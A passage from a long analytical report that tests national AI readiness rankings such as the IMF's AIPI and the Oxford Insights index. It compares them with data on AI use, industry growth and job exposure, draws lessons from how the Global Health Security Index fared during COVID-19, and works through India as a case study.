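| United Kingdom | 42.2% | 2.67 |
| Australia | 39.5% | 4.10 |
| Israel | 38.1% | 7.00 |
| Canada | 37.3% | 2.91 |
| South Korea | 37.1% | 3.73 |
| United States | 31.3% | 3.62 |
| Germany | 31.1% | 1.84 |
| Japan | 22.5% | 1.86 |

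The rank correlation is only 0.47. The share of people who use AI is about one and a half times as high in France as in the United States, but Claude use per person is barely half as high. Some of this mismatch reflects real differences, because a country can have many light users or a few heavy ones, and some is noise.

This disagreement limits how strongly any readiness score can correlate with either column. If both columns were equally noisy measures of one underlying quantity, a score that measured it perfectly would correlate at √0.47, or about 0.69, with each. Eleven countries are too few to estimate that limit precisely, but a correlation of 0.5 between readiness and use among rich countries would be a better result than it looks.

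### What predicts use

Income predicts AI use well in all the worldwide data. Misra and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between Microsoft's figures for AI use and GDP per person. In Appel and colleagues' data, a country with 1 percent more GDP per person has about 0.7 percent more Claude use per person. At that rate, a country twice as rich uses Claude about 1.6 times as much per person (2<sup>0.7</sup>), and a country ten times as rich uses it about five times as much.

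Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, tested whether something more specific to AI could improve on income. Their predictor is exposure, the degree to which a country's workers do tasks that current AI could speed up or transform. It is an average over 40 groups of occupations, weighted by how many people work in each:

exposure = Σ(workers in occupation × exposure of occupation) / Σ(workers in occupation)

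It runs from 0.14 in Burundi, where most people farm, to 0.37 in Luxembourg, which has a very large finance industry. They then used exposure, national income per person and the share of white-collar workers to predict three of the measures of use. These are the R-squared figures:

| Predictors | Claude use | ChatGPT rank | Microsoft's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure alone | 0.769 | 0.812 | 0.611 |
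| Income alone | 0.837 | 0.874 | 0.599 |
| White-collar share alone | 0.792 | 0.828 | 0.651 |
| Income and white-collar share | 0.863 | 0.908 | 0.670 |
| All three | 0.863 | 0.909 | 0.671 |

Exposure adds almost nothing to a prediction of AI use that already includes income and white-collar share. When exposure is the only predictor, an increase of 0.10 goes with about 12 times as much Claude use. With income and white-collar share in the model, the same increase goes with about 1 percent more, and the margin of error runs from less than half as much use to two and a half times as much. Adding exposure raises R-squared by at most 0.001. A column of random numbers would be expected to raise it by about 0.001 for the Claude and ChatGPT figures and 0.003 for Microsoft's.

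The share of workers in white-collar jobs by itself accounts for 91 percent of the variation in exposure across countries. So the detailed ratings of hundreds of occupations mostly reproduce the difference between countries with more office work and those with more farm work.

This tests exposure, not readiness. Exposure describes the work people do, while the AIPI describes the networks, skills and institutions around them, so the AIPI could still succeed where exposure failed. But a readiness score has to achieve a higher R-squared than income and white-collar share already do, and both are easy to look up for most countries.

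How much a new predictor must raise R-squared to be statistically significant depends on the number of countries. At the usual 5 percent level, it would have to raise R-squared from 0.863 to about 0.868 for Claude, from 0.908 to 0.912 for ChatGPT, and from 0.670 to 0.682 for Microsoft's share. These increases are small, and a readiness score with a partial correlation of 0.3, after controlling for income and white-collar share, would easily exceed the one required on Microsoft's data, raising R-squared to 0.70.

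Murugan and colleagues measured how well their models fit the countries used to build them and didn't use the models to predict any others. This favours the larger model, so exposure's failure is more convincing. A readiness score that passed this test would still need to pass one on countries left out of the fitting.

Garg and colleagues found something similar with their own country-specific measures. Across 109 countries, the share of automatable tasks that need AI had a correlation of 0.87 with overall ChatGPT use. This fell to 0.22 after they controlled for income, internet use and region. For Claude use per person, across 95 countries, the correlation fell from 0.66 to −0.12. Their measure was still correlated with the share of chatbot use that is for work, at 0.47 for ChatGPT and 0.50 for Claude.

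How much people in a country use chatbots therefore seems to depend mostly on money, connections and region, while their jobs help explain what they use them for. The AIPI may also be better at predicting use at work, since half of its pillars are about skills, jobs and the rules that businesses face. However, one of the factors Garg and colleagues controlled for, internet use, is an AIPI indicator. An infrastructure score that merely stood in for internet use could pass a test that controls for income but fail one that also controls for internet use.

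### Forecasts for European firms

Garg and colleagues also used a model that included a readiness index, the AIPI, to forecast the percentage of firms using AI in countries left out when fitting the model. The data came from Eurostat's survey and covered 206 combinations of country and sector from 23 countries. Their baseline combined the AIPI with exposure scores for each industry that were the same in every country. They then added their country-specific measure of work that needs AI.

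The typical error (root mean square) fell from 11.7 to 10.8 percentage points, and the forecasts improved for 19 of the 23 countries. If the added measure were useless and each country's forecast had an independent 50% chance of improving, 19 or more would improve about once in 770 tries.

The test shows that a better measure can predict something about European firms that the AIPI, combined with fixed industry scores, did not. It doesn't show how much the AIPI itself contributed, because both models include the index and the study's supplement reports no run without it. Without the AIPI, the error of 11.7 points might have been 15, or it might have been the same.

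Neither model includes income, so the improvement may not come from exposure. The added measure follows income very closely worldwide, so it could have helped by acting as a proxy for income differences between European countries. Two of the study's own checks fit this explanation. The measure did no better than chance at ranking sectors within a country. And after Garg and colleagues removed the averages for each country and sector, its correlation with AI use was −0.30, although it should be positive if the measure captured how industries differ between countries. They conclude that the measure picks up broad differences between countries and sectors.

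A second forecast covered 12 countries, including Bangladesh, Brazil, Kenya and South Korea. In 11 of them, country-specific scores predicted the sophistication of firms' technology better than fixed scores did. But the survey covers all kinds of business technology, from paper records to specialised software, and neither model includes a readiness index.

Comparing four forecasts of AI use, all tested on the same countries left out when fitting the models, would show what readiness adds. The forecasts would use income and white-collar share alone, those two with the AIPI, those two with exposure, and all four together. Neither Murugan and colleagues nor Garg and colleagues report this comparison, and neither group regresses later use on an earlier AIPI or Oxford score while controlling for income. The necessary data are public, because the IMF publishes its scores and Microsoft posts its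 estimates for download. Claude and ChatGPT data would be a fairer outcome measure than Microsoft's because they aren't adjusted for computer access.

### Levels and growth

Readiness might instead predict how fast AI use grows. The answer then depends heavily on how the researcher measures growth. Microsoft divides the world into a richer Global North and a poorer Global South:

| | First half of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 | Growth in points | Growth in percent |
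|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9% | 28.8% | 5.9 | 26% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 16.2% | 3.1 | 24% |

AI use grew nearly twice as fast in the North as in the South when measured in percentage points, and Microsoft describes a widening gap, but the percent growth rates were almost the same. A readiness score that is higher in the North would therefore predict growth in percentage points even if it were unrelated to growth after accounting for the starting level. A fair test would include each country's earlier level of use in the baseline, alongside income.

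Readiness looks like a poor guide to which countries have the fastest percentage growth in AI adoption. Microsoft's list of the 15 fastest growers from the first half of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026 includes South Korea, fifth on the corrected Oxford index, and Cambodia, which ranked 118th in the December version. It also includes Laos, Mongolia and Kyrgyzstan. Countries that start with low adoption can have high percentage growth by adding few users, so the list doesn't prove that readiness is irrelevant to growth.

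### Four countries that depart from their scores

A large gap between a country's ranking and its AI adoption can show what an index leaves out. The table compares four countries on two earlier indices and on Microsoft's adoption figures for the second quarter of 2026, which อินโฟเควสท์ and IT之家 reported.

| Country | AIPI score, 2023 | Tortoise rank, 2023 | Share using AI | Rank by share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
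| Singapore | 0.80 | 3 | 64.3% | 2 |
| United States | 0.77 | 1 | 33.0% | 21 |
| South Korea | Above 0.70 | 6 | 40.6% | 12 |
| United Arab Emirates | Below 0.70 | Below 10 | 73.3% | 1 |

Both indices' rankings match AI adoption in Singapore but not in the United States. For Tortoise, the mismatch has a good explanation, because its index mainly measures the capacity to build AI. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) concludes that leading in innovation and infrastructure doesn't by itself lead to wide use. That explanation doesn't apply to the AIPI, which is supposed to measure the capacity to use AI.

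However, the size of the error for the United States depends on which measure of adoption is used. In Anthropic's data, the United States is just behind South Korea and about a fifth below Singapore, while in Microsoft's data it has only half of Singapore's share. Someone who tested the AIPI against Claude use would hardly notice a problem.

Predicting AI use from income produces some of the same errors. Misra and colleagues found much more AI use in the Emirates and Singapore than GDP per person predicts, and less in the United States and Denmark. A readiness score would be most useful if it corrected these errors. Singapore's score of 0.80 is above the high-income average of 0.66, as its heavy AI use would suggest, but the United States (0.77) and Denmark (above 0.70) also score above that average, even though they use less AI than their income predicts. The Emirates' score does not indicate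 that the country would lead the world in AI use. This is a rough check, because all four countries are richer than the average high-income country and should score above it anyway.

In other cases, the AIPI does better than income. Kuwait is far richer than India but scores slightly below it on the AIPI. Based on their incomes, the 0.7 percent rule predicts at least five times as much Claude use in Kuwait as in India, or a usage index of about 1.35. But Appel and colleagues put Kuwait in their lowest quarter of countries with measured use, with an index of at most 0.36, close to India's 0.27. Mongolia is a counterexample, because its AIPI score is far above what the complexity of its economy predicts, yet it is in the same lowest quarter. Hand-picked cases can suggest why a prediction missed, but only a test on all countries can show which kind of case is more common.

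Microsoft credits the Emirates' lead to an early start. The government appointed a minister for AI in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, and began using AI in public services. Microsoft also cites a survey in which about 67 percent of people there trust AI, compared with 32 percent in the United States. None of the AIPI's indicators measures trust in AI, so the index may leave out a factor that affects adoption. But people may also come to trust AI because they use it. An active AI policy doesn't guarantee a high rank for use. Serbia has full marks for Policy Capacity on the Oxford index but isn't among Microsoft's top 25 for use.

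Part of the Emirates' lead might come from how Microsoft makes its estimate. The formula compares the number of computers in a country with its working-age population, which could inflate the figures for a business hub where many people have more than one computer. Exposure doesn't explain the lead. In Murugan and colleagues' data, the Emirates has a lower exposure score than the United States (0.281 compared with 0.323), which on its own predicts a share about 9 points lower, but in the first quarter of 2026 its share was 39 points higher.

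South Korea shows that AI use can change quickly while the conditions that readiness indices measure change little. The share of people using AI there rose from 25.9 percent in the first half of 2025 to 40.6 percent a year later, moving the country from 25th to 12th in adoption. Over roughly the same period, it fell from third to fifth on the Oxford index. Microsoft attributes the rise in use to government policy, a craze for AI-generated pictures in the style of a Japanese animation studio, and models that became much better at Korean. On questions from the Korean university entrance exam, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o 75 and GPT-5 100.

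Improvements in how well AI models handle local languages, which the AIPI doesn't measure, are a plausible explanation for the growth. Of the 15 countries where AI use grew fastest, 12 are in Asia. But Microsoft's evidence for the whole region is a benchmark in 14 languages, which include Korean and Japanese but not Thai, Mongolian, Lao or Turkish. AI use also grew by more than 30 percent in Thailand and Mongolia, so either the models also improved in languages the benchmark leaves out or something else drove the growth there.

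Japan may be the best test of that explanation. It scores above 0.70 on the AIPI but ranked 48th in use in the first quarter of 2026. If the models' poor Japanese limited use, the AIPI could have measured Japan's networks and skills correctly and still overestimated its early use. In that case, Japan should keep catching up with countries that have similar scores. Its share rose by 2.2 percentage points in the second quarter, to 24.7 percent, while the world's rose by 1.0. That is still far below the Netherlands, which had already reached 42.1 percent in the first quarter.

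## Testing the rankings against growth, jobs and crises

A country can use a lot of AI and gain little from it. Half its adults may chat with an AI assistant while productivity stagnates and the clerks AI replaced stay unemployed. A country has adapted well if its productivity has risen, its displaced workers have found new jobs and its public services have improved. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* concludes that definitive evidence of such gains at scale "is hard to find", so researchers can only partly test the rankings against these outcomes.

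Growth is the easiest outcome to compare, because the Asian Development Bank publishes real output by industry for 62 economies. But it is hard to work out how much of any growth came from AI.

Re-employment is much harder to compare. A researcher would have to know which workers lost their jobs because of AI rather than a recession, then track them the same way in many countries. The World Bank and the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, have compared how many jobs AI could affect, but that doesn't measure whether workers who lose their jobs find new ones.

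The reported benefits of AI in public services aren't measured in a common unit. The World Bank reports that an AI assistant at Singapore's tax authority saved taxpayers nearly 12,000 hours in 2024, and that AI imaging in Bangladesh raised the number of patients screened each day for diabetic eye problems by 40 percent. We can't rank the two countries from these figures. Only 0.2 percent of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

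### Growth in the industries most exposed to AI

Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, a BIS working paper, tested the AIPI against growth in 56 economies and 16 industries. They didn't compare whole countries, because a country's growth depends on oil prices, elections and much else. They asked whether the industries most exposed to AI did relatively better in well-prepared countries. Invented figures for two industries show the idea:

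| | Growth in finance | Growth in construction | Finance's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-prepared country | 5% | 2% | 3 points |
| Less prepared country | 3% | 2% | 1 point |

Finance's lead is two points larger in the well-prepared country. A boom that lifts every industry in one country, or one industry everywhere, would leave that two-point difference unchanged. The regression makes the same comparison for all industries and countries at once:

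growth = β × (country's AIPI × industry's exposure) + γ × industry's share of output + country effect + industry effect + error

Growth is the change in an industry's real output from 2022 to 2023. The exposure scores come from American data. Finance, education and information have the highest scores, and agriculture, transport and construction have the lowest.

The estimate of β was 3.04, with a standard error of 1.39. An industry near the top of the exposure scale scores 6.351 and one near the bottom scores 5.695, a difference of 0.656. In a country one standard deviation higher on the AIPI, the highly exposed industry's growth relative to the less exposed one was therefore about two percentage points higher (3.04 × 0.656). The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 3.8 points.

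This does test the index, because β could have been zero or negative, but it can't separate readiness from wealth. The AIPI is closely correlated with income per person, and the regressions have no term for income multiplied by exposure. If finance and information grew faster in rich countries that year for any reason, β would be positive even if no firm had used AI. The four pillars also give similar estimates, from 2.5 to 3.1. Even innovation and openness does about as well as skills, although it added almost nothing beyond income in predicting AI-relevant work. We would expect this similarity if each pillar were mostly a proxy for general development.

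The AIPI is dated 2023, so it doesn't come before the growth it is supposed to explain, although much of its underlying data is older. The growth period is a bigger problem, because generative AI was still new. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in an April 2023 survey that the researchers cite, only a third of companies reported using generative AI regularly in at least one part of the business. So little use seems unlikely to have added two points to growth.

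Running the same regression on growth from 2018 to 2019 would be a good check. If β were just as large for that period, generative AI couldn't be the cause. Gambacorta and colleagues don't report this check, but they did control for industrial robots, and the result hardly changed.

They also simulated how the same increase in every country's AIPI score would affect growth. On average, advanced economies gain 0.6 percentage points more than Cambodia, which gains the least, and emerging economies gain about 0.4 points more. Because the increase is the same everywhere, these differences come from the countries' mix of industries, not from how ready they already are. Luxembourg and Hong Kong gain the most because they have large financial sectors, and Norway gains relatively little because of its large mining sector.

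### A model that assumes readiness matters

Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF working paper, also conclude that AI will benefit advanced economies more. In their optimistic scenario, AI raises output after ten years by 5.4 percent in the United States, 3.5 percent in China and 2.7 percent in low-income countries. But they use the AIPI in a completely different way. They assume a productivity gain for a benchmark country and scale it for everyone else:

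country's gain = benchmark gain × (country's AIPI × country's exposure) / (benchmark's AIPI × benchmark's exposure) × country's access to AI technology

The United States has an AIPI score of 0.77 and the low-income group averages 0.35. Even with equal exposure and access, the formula gives low-income countries 45 percent of the American productivity gain (0.35/0.77). The rest of the model calculates the effects on investment, trade and output.

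Using these results to validate the AIPI would be circular, because the model would produce gains that match any set of scores it was given. Suppose countries A and B have equal exposure and access, and the assumed gain for A is 4 percent. If A scores 0.8 on the AIPI and B scores 0.4, B gains 2 percent, and the scores match the gains perfectly. If the IMF had instead used a rainfall index on which A scores 0.4 and B scores 0.8, B would gain 8 percent, and rainfall would match the gains just as well.

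The same is true of a scenario in which poorer countries raise their AIPI scores to match the best performers in their group. They gain more because the formula multiplies by the score.

Cerutti and colleagues describe their results as scenarios, not definitive forecasts, and don't claim to have tested the index. A model like this is useful for showing how unequal the gains would be if readiness mattered this much, and for comparing readiness with other obstacles. When the researchers halved the productivity gains of low-income countries and of emerging economies other than China, to represent restricted access to chips and data, the effect on American growth became more than three times the effect on low-income countries. A ministry that reads only the headline figures could easily mistake the assumed effect of readiness for a finding.

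The World Bank likewise expects the productivity benefits of AI to be more than twice as large in advanced economies as in developing ones. It attributes about two thirds of that gap to wider use of AI. This is also a projection, but if it is right, readiness affects growth mainly through how many people and firms use AI.

### Who gains and who loses work

AI could take over 14.2 percent of jobs in high-income countries and 4.5 percent in low- and middle-income countries, according to the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026). The shares of jobs that AI could make more productive are much closer, at 18.7 and 16.2 percent.

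These figures make job losses a misleading test of readiness. If a tenth of the jobs at risk disappeared everywhere, 1.42 percent of workers in high-income countries would lose their jobs, compared with 0.45 percent elsewhere. High AIPI scores would then go with about three times as much displacement, even if every displaced worker in the high-scoring countries found a new job within a month. A fairer test would compare the share of displaced workers who found comparable work in countries with similar kinds of jobs.

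*Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026), an ILO working paper, warns that developing countries may feel the disruption from AI sooner than the benefits. It estimates how many jobs AI could affect in 135 countries. For 49 countries, it also estimates how many of the workers in those jobs have internet access, partly from surveys and partly from a statistical model.

Clerks and others whose jobs AI could automate are mostly online, even in low-income countries, so a lack of internet access doesn't protect them. But many of the workers AI could help are offline. The 49 countries have about 442 million jobs that AI could make more productive, and 67 million of them, or 15 percent, have no internet access. In Mali, AI could affect 12 percent of jobs, but only a tenth of the people in those jobs are online, so just 1.2 percent of all workers both have such a job and are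 online. Nearly all shop assistants in Poland have internet access, compared with 4.3 percent in Guinea-Bissau.

This supports the IMF's decision to count internet access as part of readiness. But the index averages its components, so low tariffs can offset a lack of internet access in a country's score.

The risks also differ within countries. In high-income countries, about 17 percent of women work in jobs that AI could automate, compared with 11 percent of men. In low-income countries the figure is below 3 percent for both, but these office jobs make up a disproportionate share of the good jobs there. A national score can't show whether a country is ready to help the particular people at risk.

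Gmyrek and colleagues also compared the tasks workers do, using skills surveys from 46 countries. People in developing countries do fewer analytical tasks than people in the same occupation in richer countries. This raises another doubt about the BIS result, because Gambacorta and colleagues applied American exposure scores to every country. Finance might gain less from AI in a less prepared country simply because its staff do different work.

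The World Bank reports that generative AI has already reduced job postings in China and in the most exposed white-collar occupations in India, especially for entry-level workers. Job postings don't show what happened to the people who would have filled those jobs. The evidence on outsourcing is mixed. On one large freelance platform, the work that clients sent to developing countries fell 39 percent in 2025, while some studies suggest that AI could increase outsourcing and others find no measurable effect.

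Evidence from within countries gives more support to the idea of readiness. In China, AI brought the biggest benefits to firms that were already highly productive, in regions with strong digital infrastructure, financial systems and competitive markets. In Kenya, an AI assistant on WhatsApp advised small business owners on stock, customers and marketing, but it helped only businesses that were already doing well. Comparisons within a country hold national laws and policies constant, although richer regions still tend to have better networks. These comparisons suggest that conditions like those in the AIPI matter, but they don't test whether the index measures or weights them well.

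### A preparedness ranking that faced its test

The COVID-19 pandemic tested one preparedness ranking, the Global Health Security (GHS) Index, which scores countries' capacity to prevent, detect and respond to infectious diseases. Its first edition, published in October 2019, ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second. COVID-19 emerged at about the same time, so the scores came before the outcome, as a test of this kind requires.

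The index did badly in early tests. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health preparedness* reports a correlation of 0.31 between the index and COVID-19 deaths per million people in the first half of 2020. The correlation should have been negative if preparedness saved lives. The Joint External Evaluation, another measure of health preparedness, did no better, with a correlation of 0.37. The two measures agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.82, but this did not mean that either could predict deaths. Likewise, the correlation of 0.93 between the AIPI and the Oxford index does not show that either can predict outcomes.

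The result also depended on the date. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the major European Union countries and the United Kingdom over time:

| Period | Correlation between GHS score and COVID-19 death rate |
|---|---|
| Early in the pandemic | 0.52 |
| By the end of 2020 | None |
| By July 2021 | −0.55 |

Early in the pandemic, the countries rated best prepared appeared to be doing worst, but by July 2021 this pattern had reversed. One possible reason is that the virus first reached countries with many international travellers, which tend to be rich and have high scores.

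Reported deaths are also a poor basis for comparing countries. *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* explains that health systems generally attribute a death to COVID-19 only after a positive test, so places with few tests miss many deaths. Some countries also register deaths poorly, and political considerations seem to have prevented accurate reporting in others. A country that is good at detecting disease will therefore look worse than one that isn't. Consistent with this, *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* identifies the index's Detect score as a predictor of deaths missing from official counts.

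Researchers can avoid much of this problem by using excess mortality, the number of deaths from all causes minus the number expected from past trends. They also have to adjust for age, because COVID-19 was far more dangerous to older people, who make up a larger share of the population in rich countries.

A simple example shows how much these two corrections can matter. Suppose the virus kills 10 in every 1,000 people over 65 and 0.1 in every 1,000 younger people, in both an old country and a young one. People over 65 make up 20 percent of the old country and 3 percent of the young one. The deaths per 1,000 people are

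old country: 0.20 × 10 + 0.80 × 0.1 = 2.08

young country: 0.03 × 10 + 0.97 × 0.1 = 0.40

If the old country records all its deaths and the young one records a third of its own, the reported rates are 2.08 and 0.13. The old country looks about 16 times worse, although people of the same age face the same risk in both.

*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) made both corrections. The study covered 183 countries, according to PHCC, a public health communication centre in New Zealand. According to the GHS Index website, the vast majority of well-prepared countries had lower pandemic mortality than less prepared ones. Some of the researchers work for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that helps produce the index, so they had an interest in the result. Even so, excess deaths adjusted for age are clearly a better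 measure than reported deaths.

*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* shows how the result changes with each correction. The analysis uses deaths after 300 days and holds national income constant. A ratio above 1 means that better-prepared countries had higher death rates, and below 1 means lower rates.

| Outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 1.03 |
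| Deaths adjusted for incomplete data | 0.93 |
| Deaths adjusted for incomplete data and age | 0.90 |

A higher score on the index seems slightly harmful by the first measure and moderately helpful by the last. That last result is borderline, with a confidence interval from 0.81 to 1.00, but income alone does not explain it.

A later PHCC briefing reports that the improved result doesn't extend to islands, where scores had no meaningful relationship with excess mortality. Elsewhere, higher scores strongly predicted lower excess mortality. Islands could close their borders more easily, which may have mattered more than the capacities in the index. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) still describes the large differences between countries as incompletely explained.

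### Applying the pandemic's lessons to AI

A test of AI readiness could go wrong in the same ways. The mix of jobs matters for AI much as age did for COVID-19, because a country with many office workers has more people at risk however well it is governed. A country with detailed labour surveys and active regulators will also probably record more layoffs caused by AI, and more faulty decisions by government algorithms, than one that hardly checks, so if researchers count only recorded harms, the best-prepared countries could look the worst.

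Researchers should therefore choose the outcome, the period and the adjustments before they see how the rankings perform. Otherwise, supporters and critics of an index could probably each find a test that gives the result they want. There were good reasons to correct for age and missing deaths when testing the GHS Index, regardless of the result.

The pandemic also showed that having a capacity is different from using it. A government may have excellent laboratories and still act late or give advice that people don't trust. The United States had the highest GHS Index score in the world and went on to report more COVID-19 deaths than any other country. Its large population is part of the reason, but its first place had led many people to expect better. When the index's team studied excess mortality to improve later editions, its findings pointed to sociopolitical and governance factors, according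 to the GHS Index website.

AI rankings are open to the same problem, especially when they give points for laws and strategies. The World Bank finds that countries at all income levels struggle to enforce data protection rules, even where the law is strong on paper. It also reports that governments in all income groups widely use computerised management systems but do not widely use AI, so having the systems doesn't mean officials use AI with them.

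A better test of readiness for job losses would assess capacity and use separately. Before a wave of layoffs, researchers could record how many retraining places a country has and how many workers its unemployment insurance covers. Afterwards, they could measure how many displaced workers started retraining within six months, how long the first benefit payment took to arrive, and how many had comparable jobs a year later.

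## Using a ranking for one country: India

In 2026 the Indian press reported very different rankings for India. J.P. Morgan ranked it third in the world for AI readiness, according to *India Top AI-Ready Nation, Least Concentrated Equity Market* (2026). Rediff's *India Emerges As A Leader In Digital Economy And AI* (2026) reported that it was fourth for AI performance. Business Standard's *India among top 10 emerging markets in AI readiness* (2026) reported that the World Bank placed it among the top ten emerging markets. It ranks 72nd on the AIPI, according to the government portal IndiaAI.

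### India's positions

| Source | Edition or period | India's rank | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 2025 | 3 | 36 |
| Tortoise | 2024 | 10 | 83 |
| OECD Going Digital | 2025 | 25 | 44 |
| Oxford Insights | 2025, corrected | 27 | 195 |
| AGILE | 2025 | 34 | 40 |
| Global Index on Responsible AI | 2026 | 46 | 135 |
| Microsoft, share using AI | Second half of 2025 | 64 | 147 |
| AIPI | 2023 | 72 | 174 |

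India's ranks in *Are We Ready for AI?* range from 4th in an older edition of Stanford's tool to 65th on the AIPI, partly because the lists differ in length. Relative to list length, India does worst on AGILE, where only six countries rank below it. But AGILE leaves out about 150 countries, and India would probably outrank most of them.

Comparing India with one other country on every list that includes both is safer. In the editions that *Are We Ready for AI?* used, Estonia scores higher than India on the AIPI (76 to 49 out of 100), the Oxford index, the OECD's index and the responsible AI index. India scores higher on Tortoise's index (24 to 12) and Stanford's (27 to 10), the two that give weight to national totals.

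### What the tests show

J.P. Morgan called the United States "the most vibrant and prepared country for AI", which suggests that the bank took its ranking from Stanford's vibrancy tool. That tool measures AI activity, so calling its results readiness changes their meaning.

India's size explains much of its high place there. India has about 16 percent of the world's AI talent, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India's progress and gaps in ethical AI*. That is slightly less than its size would predict, since it has nearly 18 percent of the world's people. The Free Press Journal reports that India also ranks first for the spread of AI skills and for AI hiring, which size doesn't explain because both are rates. Stanford usually takes such figures from LinkedIn, a networking site for professionals, so they describe India's office workers far better than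 its farmers.

Stanford's scores are also further apart than its ranks suggest. Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* gives the United States 78.60, China 36.95, India 21.59 and South Korea 17.24. India is about 15 points behind China and 4 ahead of South Korea.

In the same article, India rises from seventh for 2023 to third for 2024. Lokmat Times' *India jumps to No. 3 on Global AI Vibrancy Index* (2025) reports that Priyank Kharge, a minister in the state of Karnataka, presented this as progress in research, talent and responsible AI. But Stanford's older edition, which also used 2023 data, ranked India fourth. Stanford most likely recalculated the 2023 ranking after cutting the tool from 42 indicators to 23. If so, India dropped from fourth to seventh because of the redesign, then rose to third when a year of new data was added. That supports the minister's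 claim of a real rise, at least on the indicators Stanford now uses.

Oxford Insights gives no such figure. India ranked 45th in the older edition that *Are We Ready for AI?* used and now ranks 27th. Iida and colleagues attribute the rise to measures in 2025, including new governance guidelines and a planned AI steering group, but the redesign of the index may account for part of it.

Sources that give India the same AIPI score, 0.49, rank it differently. IndiaAI ranks it 72nd of 174, while *Are We Ready for AI?* ranks it 65th of 191, which is more economies than the index covers. The IMF has since withdrawn nine economies' scores, so India could be anywhere from 63rd to 72nd among the remaining 165. Rounding adds about three places of uncertainty, because a score reported as 0.49 could be anything from 0.485 to 0.495.

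The score is also old. Almost a quarter of it comes from opinions that executives most likely gave in 2019 or earlier, before India passed its data protection law in 2023. The IMF gives no rank interval for India, while India's interval on the responsible AI index is 37th to 55th.

A newer Indian index can't serve as an independent check because it includes the AIPI. Dubey and Chakraborty, at the National Institute of Public Finance and Policy in New Delhi, average three standardised measures: AI patents per million people, AI venture capital as a share of GDP, and the AIPI. Even if the three measures were uncorrelated with one another, the index would have a correlation of 0.58 (1/√3) with the AIPI.

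India's AIPI score of 0.49 is high for its income. Lower-middle-income countries average 0.38 in Mandon's list of scores, and India's income is near the middle of that group, so 0.38 is a fair rough prediction. India scores 0.11 above that, and slightly above even the upper-middle-income average of 0.47. Predictions of AIPI scores from income are typically off by about 0.06. If those errors follow a bell curve, only about one country in 25 would beat its prediction by as much as India does. The total score doesn't show which pillars produce the gap, and the cause could be policy, a large technology industry or generous answers from executives.

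India also uses more AI than most countries with similar incomes. Microsoft estimates that 15.7 percent of its working-age people used generative AI in the second half of 2025, up from 14.2 percent in the first half. The average is 10.9 percent across the 30 other countries that *Are We Ready for AI?* lists as lower-middle-income, and only Lebanon, Viet Nam and the Philippines are above India. India's 15.7 percent is roughly 150 million people, more than twice as many users as in the United States. But India's use of Claude per working-age person was about a quarter of the world average in August 2025.

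It is still uncertain whether all this AI use makes India better off. IANS (2026), an Indian news agency, reports from the *World Development Report 2026* that AI weather forecasts in the state of Telangana saved some small farmers up to $560 each. The report also warns that AI could take over call-centre and entry-level technology jobs. Readers cannot learn from any readiness score which effect will be larger.

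### For a minister choosing where to invest

A minister can ignore the overall rank and compare India's pillar scores with those of countries at a similar income level. The table uses the corrected Oxford index, and its last row shows Microsoft's estimates of AI use.

| | India | Viet Nam | Philippines | Egypt | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Capacity | 96.0 | 53.5 | 84.5 | 100.0 | 69.0 |
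| AI Infrastructure | 63.3 | 57.4 | 49.5 | 47.7 | 39.2 |
| Governance | 64.0 | 88.1 | 83.3 | 67.5 | 70.6 |
| Public Sector Adoption | 79.1 | 73.2 | 69.2 | 60.1 | 62.1 |
| Development and Diffusion | 54.9 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 47.7 | 35.5 |
| Resilience | 59.5 | 43.3 | 58.2 | 61.1 | 70.7 |
| Share using AI | 15.7% | 23.5% | 18.3% | 13.4% | 8.1% |

India scores lowest on Development and Diffusion, but it ranks first among the five countries in that area and 25th in the world. It scores nine points higher on Governance, where it ranks last among the five and about 76th in the world. Someone who looked only at India's scores would wrongly conclude that its main weakness is Development and Diffusion rather than Governance.

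That doesn't mean the minister should spend on governance. All four other countries score higher on governance, but two of them use more AI than India and two use less. Viet Nam adopted an AI law in 2025, whereas India chose guidelines. If that difference explains part of the gap, copying the law might raise India's score without leading more firms to use AI. The minister needs to see which indicators produced the score of 64, and Oxford Insights' dataset is public.

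Officials should treat the AIPI the same way, and they can ask the IMF for the data to compare India with Viet Nam on each indicator. They should set aside the old opinion surveys and concentrate on things a budget can change, such as the cost of internet access. They shouldn't expect India to rise much in the ranking as a result. If India's fixed broadband score improved by a tenth of the gap between the worst and best countries, its AIPI score would rise by 0.0025, which is less than one place.

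National figures also don't show differences within India. Iida and colleagues report that the government has acquired 38,000 graphics processors, the chips that run AI, against a target of 10,000. That is about 27 per million people. Outlook Business reports that smaller cities have yet to benefit fully from schemes like this. The minister therefore also needs figures by state and city size.

The World Bank advises countries to adopt existing AI tools first, then adapt them to local needs, and only later invest in building advanced AI of their own, according to NDTV. For a minister who accepts that order of spending, India's third place for AI activity matters less than whether a clinic in a small town has a reliable connection.

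### For a forecaster

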